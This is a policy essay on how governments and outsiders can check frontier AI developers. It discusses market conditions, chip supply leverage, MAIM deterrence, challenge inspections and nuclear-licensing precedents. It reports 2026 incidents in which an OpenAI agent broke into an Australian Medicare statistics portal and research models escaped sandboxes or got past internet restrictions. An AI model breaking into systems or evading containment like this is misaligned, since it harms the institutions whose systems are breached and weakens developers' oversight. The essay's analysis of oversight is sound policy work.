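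Another appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out in July 2026. On timing alone, it has the best record of the three, because OpenAI announced a pause in training the next month, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. But the Hugging Face breach also happened in July, and it gave OpenAI a reason to slow down regardless of the appeal.

None of these appeals carried a penalty for ignoring it, so *L* was little more than embarrassment. They may still have raised *p* for later threats by showing legislators and employees how many others shared their view. A letter is more effective when its signers can act on it, as OpenAI's staff could in 2023.

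### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. By the time of the announcement, the Hugging Face breach had been public for a month, and OpenAI had known for nearly as long that its agents were probably responsible. The timing therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI paused because of what it had learned or because of what others were asking it to do.

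OpenAI's September pause is easier to interpret. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

Reports differ on when the model bypassed its internet restrictions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) puts the incident on 20 September, while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts it on 2 September. If Press Trust of India is right, OpenAI stopped training the same day, before the public knew about the incident. If NDTV is right, OpenAI stopped 18 days later, which makes it much more plausible that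 outside pressure contributed to the decision or that OpenAI was slow to detect the incident.

The way the pause ended also suggests that OpenAI was responding to a technical problem. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. Before restarting, OpenAI fixed these flaws, tightened its network and barred internet access during frontier training. Political pressure had not eased by then, and the midterm elections were still a month away.

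Outside pressure may nevertheless have made OpenAI more willing to stop. When its engineers saw unauthorised traffic from its agents in May, before outsiders knew of any problem, no pause was publicly reported. In September, it paused after a brief escape. The company may have become more cautious because another public breach would have been so damaging, or because it had learned in July what such traffic could mean. An 11-day pause is also a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a model, so moderate pressure or worry would be enough to justify one.

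Several kinds of evidence could help to settle the matter:

- Dated records of who first proposed each pause and what they had just learned.
- Any rule, written before the incidents, that named the events that should trigger a pause.
- OpenAI's response to similar incidents that nobody outside the company knew about.
- The behaviour of developers that faced the same public pressure but had found no such fault in their own systems.

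An embedded evaluator with access to internal records could check the first three. On the public evidence, OpenAI's own findings probably triggered the September pause, and the cause of the August pause is unclear.

Outsiders had even less influence over the restart of training. OpenAI appears to have announced it on 23 October, the day after METR and Redwood published the summary of their monitoring pilot. Anyone who thought the repairs inadequate would have learned of the restart about three weeks after it happened.

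## What other governments can do

Most countries host no frontier developer, so their governments can't refuse one a permit, question its staff or inspect its offices. But these countries share the risks. An AI agent can reach a server in Canberra as easily as one in Chicago, and a virus designed with a model's help would cross borders.

International law gives such a country a claim in principle. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, a tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for fumes that had damaged land in Washington State, because a country may not let anyone use its territory to cause serious harm in another country. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, so it would probably have to agree to a case about an American training run. The tribunal also required clear evidence of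 serious harm, which nobody has before a model exists.

A government that can't rely on a court has to find something else that the developer, or the developer's own government, wants or fears.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research public medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what followed from official emails and text messages. The dates below are in Australian time, which is why some reports put the breach on 18 June instead.

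| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
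| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | 109 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety law and a regulator | 144 |

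OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and ministers called the impact minor. The delay was more serious. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company wanted to understand the facts first and should have given notice much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia depended on a foreign company to learn about an intrusion into its own computers, and Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

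Officials weren't eager for publicity either. Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The government has since released its review's 18 recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

Sam Altman declined to attend the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify victims at once, even with partial information. He said the company now monitored models in real time during training tests, which had let it alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Cutting the delay from 83 days to two is a large improvement, but OpenAI had other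 reasons to make it after the Hugging Face breach, and Australia gained no say over what the company trains.

No one faced charges. The federal police opened no case because nobody had made a formal complaint, and OpenAI had probably committed no crime under existing Australian law, according to Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel, mert az OpenAI ágensének betörése a mai törvények* (2026). The review recommends considering a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

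### Conditions for entering a market

Australia plans to make safety duties a condition of doing business there. The main duties for frontier companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), would be to control security at every stage of development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and publish their safety frameworks. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027 but hasn't published a draft or said which companies the law would cover.

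If the duties covered training abroad, Australia could demand evidence about a training run it has no power to stop, but it would need people able to judge that evidence. The Australian Computer Society asked where the plan provided for such people, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

A country with a small market can impose only a small penalty by excluding a developer. Suppose the developer from the earlier example, with $47 billion in annual revenue, has sales spread across countries in proportion to national income. Australia accounts for roughly 1.5 per cent of the world economy, so exclusion would cost the developer about $700 million a year. The European Union, which can already order a model off its market, accounts for about 17 per cent, so exclusion there would cost about $8 billion a year. If continuing a project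 is worth $2 billion to the developer, Australia's threat fails even if the developer is certain that Australia will carry it out. The EU's threat works if the developer sees more than a 25 per cent chance of losing a year's sales there.

Australia might also hesitate to carry out a ban, because it would deprive Australian businesses of the best models. The government wants AI investment, and OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A developer is more likely to believe a threat of a modest sanction, such as a delayed product approval, than a threat of permanent exclusion. If several countries adopted the same conditions, the developer would have more to lose by refusing them, and it would not have to satisfy a different evaluator in each country.

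### Machines, memory and chips

A few countries control inputs that AI developers can't easily buy elsewhere. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

| Input | Main suppliers | Governments with most control | When developers would feel a cut-off |
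|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | ASML | Netherlands, with the United States and Germany through key parts | Mostly after a year or more |
| Advanced chip manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States | Within months |

None of these governments can switch off chips developers have already installed. A cut-off would mainly affect later training runs, so it suits objections to continued expansion better than objections to a run already under way.

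Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands probably could not credibly threaten American developers with an embargo on chips or chipmaking equipment. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and South Korea on American troops. The Netherlands could stop ASML from exporting its chipmaking machines, but they contain American technology, so the US government could retaliate against the company. All three countries would also lose a great deal of revenue. The Dutch and Japanese governments did restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, but they were mainly targeting China and had American support.

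A Dutch dispute with China shows what can happen when a supplier acts against a much larger power. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of Nexperia chips from its territory, and carmakers began to run short of them. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

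Supplier countries could make a smaller demand more credibly. Belfield proposes unique identifiers and a registry for advanced chips. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan jointly required buyers to register large installations, they would learn where the next frontier runs could take place. Each country could apply the requirement to new sales without announcing a boycott, and a developer would probably accept some paperwork rather than have its order delayed.

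### Building a model of their own

Countries that can't influence the leading developers might try to develop frontier AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial research and computing resources that couldn't sustain frontier development alone. Such a country's economy and armed forces may fall behind if it avoids foreign models, but if it adopts them, the supplier can restrict its access or exploit its data.

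The partnership would pool chips, researchers and specialised data, but it would start far behind. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the clusters the blueprint counts, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap if US capacity did not grow.

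The blueprint extends past growth to project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the most expensive cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The EU's commitments of at least €20 billion would therefore pay for roughly one leading cluster in 2028, and even that may be optimistic. For 2026 the blueprint projects a run costing $1.1 billion, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted $5 billion to $10 billion. A note in the blueprint says that its cost figures rest on an unreliable method, and the training costs exclude staff.

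The talent estimate needs even more caution. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They took the list from Google Scholar's "machine learning" label. Someone who left India as a student and has worked in California for 20 years counts towards the 87, whether or not she would consider moving. Citation counts also measure the influence of papers, but the partnership would need engineers who have recently run very large training jobs.

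The greatest weakness is the supply of chips. According to the blueprint's notes, adequate computing power in practice means American-produced processors, and its plans assume continued access to them. A project meant to protect its members from American pressure could therefore stop if Washington refused an export licence. Belfield's version avoids this problem by putting the United States in charge of a joint project with its allies, but the allies would then have less freedom to object to American decisions.

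The blueprint gives Airbus as a precedent for such cooperation. Airbus succeeded, but it began in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. A frontier AI project would have to catch up much faster. The race model also suggests that another competitor might make everyone less careful.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that the project would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because it would train experts and build computing centres. This argument is the most useful one for objectors, because a foreign ministry with competent engineers can examine a developer's claims without matching its largest model. A testing institute would also cost far less than a frontier project.

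### Threatening to disable a rival's project

The most dangerous proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They predict that if one state came close to overwhelming dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that the threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in this position.

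MAIM works only if rivals can see when a project is becoming dangerous and the state that owns it believes they would disable it despite the risk of war. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if the project succeeded, has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, and expects to lose 10 units to retaliation. It gains from attacking if it thinks the project is more than 20 per cent likely to succeed. If it attacks at 25 per cent, and its estimates are accurate, three of every four such attacks will hit projects that would have failed anyway. Better information would prevent many of these attacks.

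In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues mainly that rivals' AI progress is hard to observe. Counting chips and data centres can miss a breakthrough in method, as the surprise over the Chinese developer DeepSeek suggested, or raise false alarms. More aggressive spying might provide better information, but it could also look like preparation for sabotage.

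Other critics accept more of the theory but doubt that it is stable. In a RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025) question the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because MAIM would require a state to attack first, over something its rival might be about to do, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the line for intervention has to be earlier and clearer. If states wait until AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, they may have too little time to act.

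In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that deterrence has never required perfect information, and that a project with huge data centres and many employees is hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. States could also use talks to clarify which activities they would not tolerate. The original strategy suggests inspections and agreed steps of escalation to reduce misunderstandings.

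The reply is convincing about whether large projects exist, but less so about how far along they are. Even with full access to the records, OpenAI needed weeks to discover what its own agent had done in Australia, and a foreign intelligence service would have less information. The breach also suggests a danger that a government that found a rogue American agent in its power grid might reasonably mistake an accident for sabotage.

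MAIM offers little to a country like Australia, which can't credibly threaten a great power and would still suffer if two great powers misjudged each other. It would benefit from the better information that MAIM requires, and it could seek that information through a treaty.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives even a small member state a remarkable right. It can demand an inspection at any location in another member state, including a private factory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries it out as follows:

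1. The requesting state sends the location and its reasons to the organisation's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council.
2. The Council has 12 hours to block the request as frivolous, abusive or beyond the convention's scope. This takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither of the two states involved takes part.
3. The Director-General gives the other state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border or airport.
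4. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the inspected state must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site. It must bring the inspectors to the site's perimeter within 36 hours.
5. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. They must get some access inside the perimeter within 108 hours of arriving in the country.
6. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the inspected state agrees.
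7. The inspectors complete a final report within 30 days. The Council considers whether the state broke the convention, and can take a serious case to the United Nations.

The inspected state can protect secrets through "managed access". For example, it can cover equipment, shut down computers or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

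No state has requested such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. A government that accuses another may have to reveal how it got its information, and an inspection that finds nothing can embarrass the accuser and help the suspect. The United States was embarrassed this way in 1993, when it claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran and inspectors found none. States also fear that others will request inspections of them in return, and they can often raise a suspicion privately. In Syria, investigators used other procedures.

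The right to request an inspection may have deterred some violations even though nobody has used it, but there is no good way to count them. An AI treaty could make requests less politically difficult by making many inspections routine, so that a visit wouldn't imply an accusation. It could also let a technical body request an inspection when its data looked wrong.

The timetable would also need to change, because a chemical inspection can take eight and a half days from the first notice to the end of the visit, and a developer could copy or delete a model in far less time. Removing 100,000 chips would be much harder, so inspectors would have a better chance of establishing that a large run took place than of recovering the model.

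### An inspection body for AI

Proposals for an AI inspection body differ mainly in whom it would inspect. Belfield's International AI Agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. It would first help set common safeguards, then monitor whether states enforced them, and eventually try out data centre inspections. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) propose that an international body certify countries instead of companies, as aviation bodies assess national regulators. MIRI's draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go much further, prohibiting training above a fixed amount of computation and providing for challenge inspections.

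| Proposal | What the body would check | Pressure on states to comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency | National safeguards, then data centres | Only compliant states could import advanced chips | Gives little leverage over the United States, which controls much of the chip supply |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | Each country's system of oversight | Others refuse its AI-based products and may withhold chips | A certified regulator may still be lenient with its own companies |
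| MIRI's agreement | Chips, training runs and some research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Both would have to give up a race they hope to win |

Certification would be the easiest plan for a bystander country to start, since the country could join with other importers and set conditions on its own market. But only the strictest plan would clearly stop a dangerous training run, and that plan depends most on the consent of the two leading powers.

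All three need a way to check what chips are doing without exposing a company's secrets. Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. If a developer secretly diverted 1 per cent of its declared chips, a random check of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The check would miss any chips at a data centre the developer had never declared, which is why a registry of chips matters.

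*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, finds that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check whether others are complying with an agreement. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. The methods overlap, so a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat. But some of the technology still needs to be built or stress-tested. Better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, could also make large data centres a less reliable sign of frontier work.

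In the summer's monitoring pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found flaws despite restrictions on their work, which is encouraging for managed access. But OpenAI had invited them and could have ended the visit. No AI treaty yet gives inspectors a right to stay, so nobody has tested these methods against a government determined to cheat.

A country without a frontier AI developer should also care about who can request an inspection. If the United States and China agreed to inspect only each other, Australia would have to ask one of them to raise its concern. A rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's would serve Australia better, because it could request an inspection itself and the developer's government would need 31 votes to block it.

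## How outsiders fared with nuclear power, genetic engineering and climate engineering

Outsiders have tried to stop or change projects in nuclear power, genetic engineering and climate engineering, and some in each field have succeeded. These cases provide evidence of what happens after an outsider objects, unlike the right to demand a chemical weapons inspection, which no state has ever used.

### The agency that promoted and regulated reactors

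In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing rules strict enough to hold back a new industry. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said the AEC's rules were too weak.

Dan Ford, a Harvard economist in his twenties, became one of these outsiders almost by accident. In the spring of 1971 he came across an official notice giving interested groups 30 days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts. He took it to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at MIT, which filed a petition hours before the deadline. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a book chapter from the 1970s, describes what followed.

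The scientists learned from objectors in Chicago that an emergency cooling system had failed a test. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, this system must flood the core within a minute or so, or the fuel will start to melt. In late 1970 the AEC tested a small model of the system in Idaho. Computer programs had predicted that it would work, but escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The test showed that the programs were unreliable, and the AEC was using such programs to decide whether reactors were safe. However, the model was too crude to show that real reactors would fail.

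In June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued interim safety criteria that every reactor then operating or seeking a licence could meet. Objectors attacked the criteria in several licensing cases, so the AEC moved the whole subject to a national hearing, which opened in January 1972. The AEC refused to let the objectors subpoena documents or witnesses. When their lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, it released most of the papers he wanted, and others reached him in unmarked envelopes.

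Many of the AEC's own specialists turned out to share the objectors' doubts. Morris Rosen, who headed a branch of its reactor standards division, had rejected the basic logic of the criteria before the AEC adopted them. A metallurgist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory read out the names of 28 colleagues with reservations. Ford had never studied physics at college, and his scientist colleagues knew little about reactor engineering when they started. They could challenge the AEC without matching its expertise by looking for the weakest point in its case and having Cherry and Ford question its experts about it.

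Those experts had little protection. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post the month the hearing opened. Curtis Haire, who managed reactor safety research for a contractor in Idaho, testified that the AEC's censorship of his laboratory's reports inhibited open discussion. He later lost that position, though officials denied that this was a reprisal.

After the hearing sessions ended in July 1973, the AEC lowered the highest fuel-rod temperature it would accept in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required more cautious calculations. This was a real change, but Rosen's deputy had wanted some reduction in reactor power until better experiments were available. The AEC also continued to rely largely on computer programs when licensing reactors.

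The following year Congress abolished the AEC. President Gerald Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and development. The objectors can claim only part of the credit, because supporters of nuclear power also wanted to separate safety from research and development, and the 1973 oil crisis had given Congress another reason to create an energy research agency.

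The US Commerce Department would have a similar mix of duties in AI under the FRONTIER Act. It already promotes American AI exports, and its Secretary would also decide whether to stop a dangerous model.

### Getting into a licensing hearing

Someone who wants to contest a reactor licence, known as an intervenor, has to do three things:

1. File on time. The NRC publishes a notice of the application and has normally allowed 60 days for a response.
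2. Show an interest that the licence could affect. Living within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor is usually enough.
3. Submit at least one admissible "contention". This is a specific dispute with the application, relevant to the licensing decision, with facts or expert opinion to support it.

A licensing board decides whether to admit the intervenor and then hears the case. The intervenor can argue that a plant would break the NRC's rules, but normally can't argue that the rules are too weak.

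The distance rule is much easier to meet than the federal courts' usual test of injury. A person who lives 30 miles away doesn't have to prove that an accident is likely or that it would harm them more than their neighbours. Legislators who wanted a similar rule for AI would need another way to define who is at risk, because a model's effects don't weaken with distance.

Once admitted, an intervenor needs money. In the 1970s, lawyers' fees in a complicated case could exceed $100,000 and expert witnesses could cost another $40,000 to $50,000, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings*. In 1974, a North Carolina group without a lawyer agreed to a faster type of hearing. It didn't realise that this meant giving up the right to present any evidence that wasn't already accepted fact, including the journal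 articles it had collected on radiation.

### Results from 116 reactors

Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, examined 116 reactor units for which companies sought permits between 1966 and 1974. Well-funded groups with lawyers won a major change on only 4 per cent of the issues they raised, four victories in all. Two concerned procedure, and in the other two the groups forced a plant to install cooling towers. Private individuals and state governments acting without these groups won no major changes.

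Yet intervenors often delayed construction permits, depending on what they argued about. A plant whose builder applied in 1966 without opposition could expect its permit in about 18 months. Cohen estimates that particular issues added the following:

| Issue | Extra months | Extra cost of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in an emergency | 18.3 | 15.8% |
| Quality control, evacuation and security plans | 12.4 | 10.4% |
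| Adequacy of the environmental review | 6.9 | 5.6% |

Arguments about procedure had no clear effect, so stalling tactics alone don't explain these delays. In every case, the licensing boards refused to rule on the emergency issues, usually because the argument challenged the AEC's own rules. Intervenors therefore caused the longest delays with arguments they formally lost. Cohen thinks this happened because the AEC had no settled way to decide how much risk of catastrophe was acceptable.

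The cost figures are uncertain because only about a third of the plants were complete, and Cohen relied on the owners' estimates for the rest. Intervenors may also have chosen plants with weaknesses, which would have needed longer reviews anyway. Cohen warns against counting the whole delay as waste, since the regulator was examining safety more thoroughly than it otherwise would have.

Observers at the time were harsher about the hearings. Duffey reviews *Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, a 1974 book by the political scientist Steven Ebbin and the physicist Raphael Kasper, in an article of the same name. Ebbin and Kasper judged the process a failure that was heavily weighted against citizens, who had little money, while power companies passed their costs on to customers. Among other remedies, they proposed that applicants fund intervenors and that the government pay for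 independent assessment centres. Duffey, a nuclear engineer who had worked for the AEC, expected the companies to hate the idea of funding intervenors.

### Calvert Cliffs

Intervenors did better when they went to court. The National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind the collider suit, took effect in January 1970. Under the AEC's rules, a hearing board would consider non-radiation effects only if somebody raised them, even effects such as hot water discharged into a bay. A coalition sued to oppose the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland.

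In July 1971 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* that judges could make agencies follow the procedures of the National Environmental Policy Act. The court wrote that the commission could not sit back "like an umpire" and wait for others to argue. It had to examine the environmental effects itself at every stage. Objectors therefore no longer had to find and pay an expert before anyone would study a nuclear plant's effect on fish.

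According to Wikipedia's article on *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the AEC halted all licensing for 18 months while it rewrote its rules. That seems exaggerated, because Cohen's sample alone includes nine construction permits and six operating licences issued in 1972. But Cohen does find a large backlog, because the AEC also had to review again plants it had recently licensed.

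The Calvert Cliffs plant received an operating licence in 1974 and began producing power the next year. The court had ordered the AEC to study the plant's environmental effects but left it free to approve the plant afterwards.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) planned to open a reactor at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, New York, by 1973. It expected to spend $65 million to $75 million, according to Newsday's *Nuclear plants not clean energy*. The company enlarged the design and fell far behind schedule. The plant was still unfinished in March 1979, when about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Regulators then paid much more attention to emergency planning.

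Suffolk County's objection to the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island concerned something the county knew well, its own roads. The county has water on three sides, and its traffic is heavy even on an ordinary day. In 1983 its legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be evacuated safely after an accident, and it refused to help draw up a plan. Roberts (1986) explains in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, a White House memo, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required an evacuation plan and a test of it before it would issue an operating licence, and that local officials usually took part in the test. The county had no authority over nuclear safety, but the licensing process relied on its cooperation.

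LILCO finished the plant in 1984 and wrote its own evacuation plan. The NRC later changed its rules so that it could assume local officials would do their best in a real emergency, even if they had refused to plan for one. This made the county's refusal less of an obstacle. Meanwhile, the state had created the Long Island Power Authority, which could buy LILCO's shares or assets and close the plant.

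Under a deal reported by the Los Angeles Times (1988), New York would buy the $5.3 billion plant for $1, and LILCO could raise its rates by 5 per cent a year for at least three years and perhaps ten. Compounded, those increases would raise bills by 16 per cent after three years or 63 per cent after ten. The state and the company signed a final agreement in 1989. About six weeks later the NRC acted on the licence anyway, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*.

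Richard Kessel, who later ran the Long Island Power Authority, told the Long Island Press that Shoreham would have operated commercially if the state had not made the deal to close it. The county's refusal kept the finished plant idle for about five years, which gave the state time to negotiate, but the refusal alone didn't close the plant. Electricity customers paid most of the cost of the closure.

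### The health and climate costs of fewer reactors

The harm went beyond customers' bills. Power stations that burn fossil fuels kill people through air pollution, so an objector who stops a reactor may cause more deaths than they prevent.

In *Electricity generation and health* (2007), Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimate that air pollution from European power stations causes about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 18.4 from oil, 2.8 from gas and 0.05 from nuclear power. Running at 70 per cent of its 809-megawatt capacity, Shoreham would have produced about 5 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, generating that electricity from gas instead would have caused about 14 more deaths a year, and generating it from oil about 91 more.

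The county feared a rare disaster. An accident that killed 10,000 people would have to happen more often than about once every 700 years to outweigh even the lower figure. The Rasmussen report, a federal study from 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three Mile Island melted four years later, after a few hundred reactor-years of American operation, so the report may have been too optimistic, but that accident released little radiation. On these numbers, closing a finished reactor probably caused more deaths than it prevented, though the calculation leaves out waste and the cost of abandoning land after an accident.

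Other researchers have made much larger estimates. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), calculate that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 1971 and 2009. In a published comment, Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected to the comparison with fossil fuels, because countries could also have invested in efficiency and renewable energy. That objection is stronger for the future than for the 1970s, when wind and solar power were very expensive.

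Peter Lang's *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017) estimates that if the nuclear industry had kept growing at its early pace, it could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The estimate assumes that reactors would have kept getting cheaper for decades as companies built more of them, an assumption nobody can check.

Even if Lang's total were right, objectors would be responsible for only part of it. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, interest rates rose and many builders managed their projects badly. The delays Cohen links to intervention raised costs by roughly 6 to 16 per cent, while Shoreham's cost rose about seventyfold before adjusting for inflation. Cohen's percentages don't capture the intervenors' whole effect, because intervenors also influenced the general rules, which added costs even at plants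 nobody contested.

Germany offers a better test because it closed working reactors after 2011 following decades of protest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) finds that coal-fired power and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. It estimates that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year and cost a total of $12 billion a year. A defender of the closures could fairly criticize the government for not shutting its coal plants first, but the extra coal pollution still harmed people.

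An objection to AI could do the same kind of hidden harm. If it delayed a model that would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, nobody could identify the patients who died because of the delay.

### Fewer hearings for new reactors

The US government now wants more reactors and faster licences. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its procedures (Executive Order 14300). The NRC has proposed deciding within 18 months whether a company can build and operate a new reactor. Congress had set a limit of 25 months, according to JD Supra's *NRC Proposed Rule Seeks to Streamline and Accelerate Adjudicatory Proceedings* (2026).

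The NRC must hold hearings on certain licences even if nobody objects, and a rule that took effect on 15 May 2026 gives it more flexibility in how it runs them. In June it delegated these hearings to its executive director for operations, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026). The executive director also leads the staff who review applications, so the hearings may become a weaker check on their work. Local people may find them easier to attend, though, since the NRC wants to hold them as close to the site as possible.

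The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a rule proposed in March, would affect intervenors more directly. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, finds that it would significantly change the time limits but barely alter the tests for interest and contentions. The proposal would also end boards' discretion to admit people who can't show an interest. This would make little difference, because boards have rarely used that discretion, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026).

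Requiring organisations to hire a lawyer could matter more. It might have prevented the North Carolina group's mistake in 1974, but it would exclude any group that couldn't afford a lawyer. The NRC says the changes would keep hearings fair to all parties, but this claim would be more credible if it also proposed to help poorer groups pay.

### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

In the mid-1970s biologists learned to move genes from one organism to another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. When Harvard planned a special laboratory for the work, a local newspaper revealed a dispute among the university's scientists, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the issue.

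The council held two crowded public hearings in the summer of 1976. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also created a board to examine the question. The council could define those experiments easily because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, had sorted laboratories into four levels of containment. The moratorium applied to the top two. No comparable scale existed for Bloomington's ban on superintelligence.

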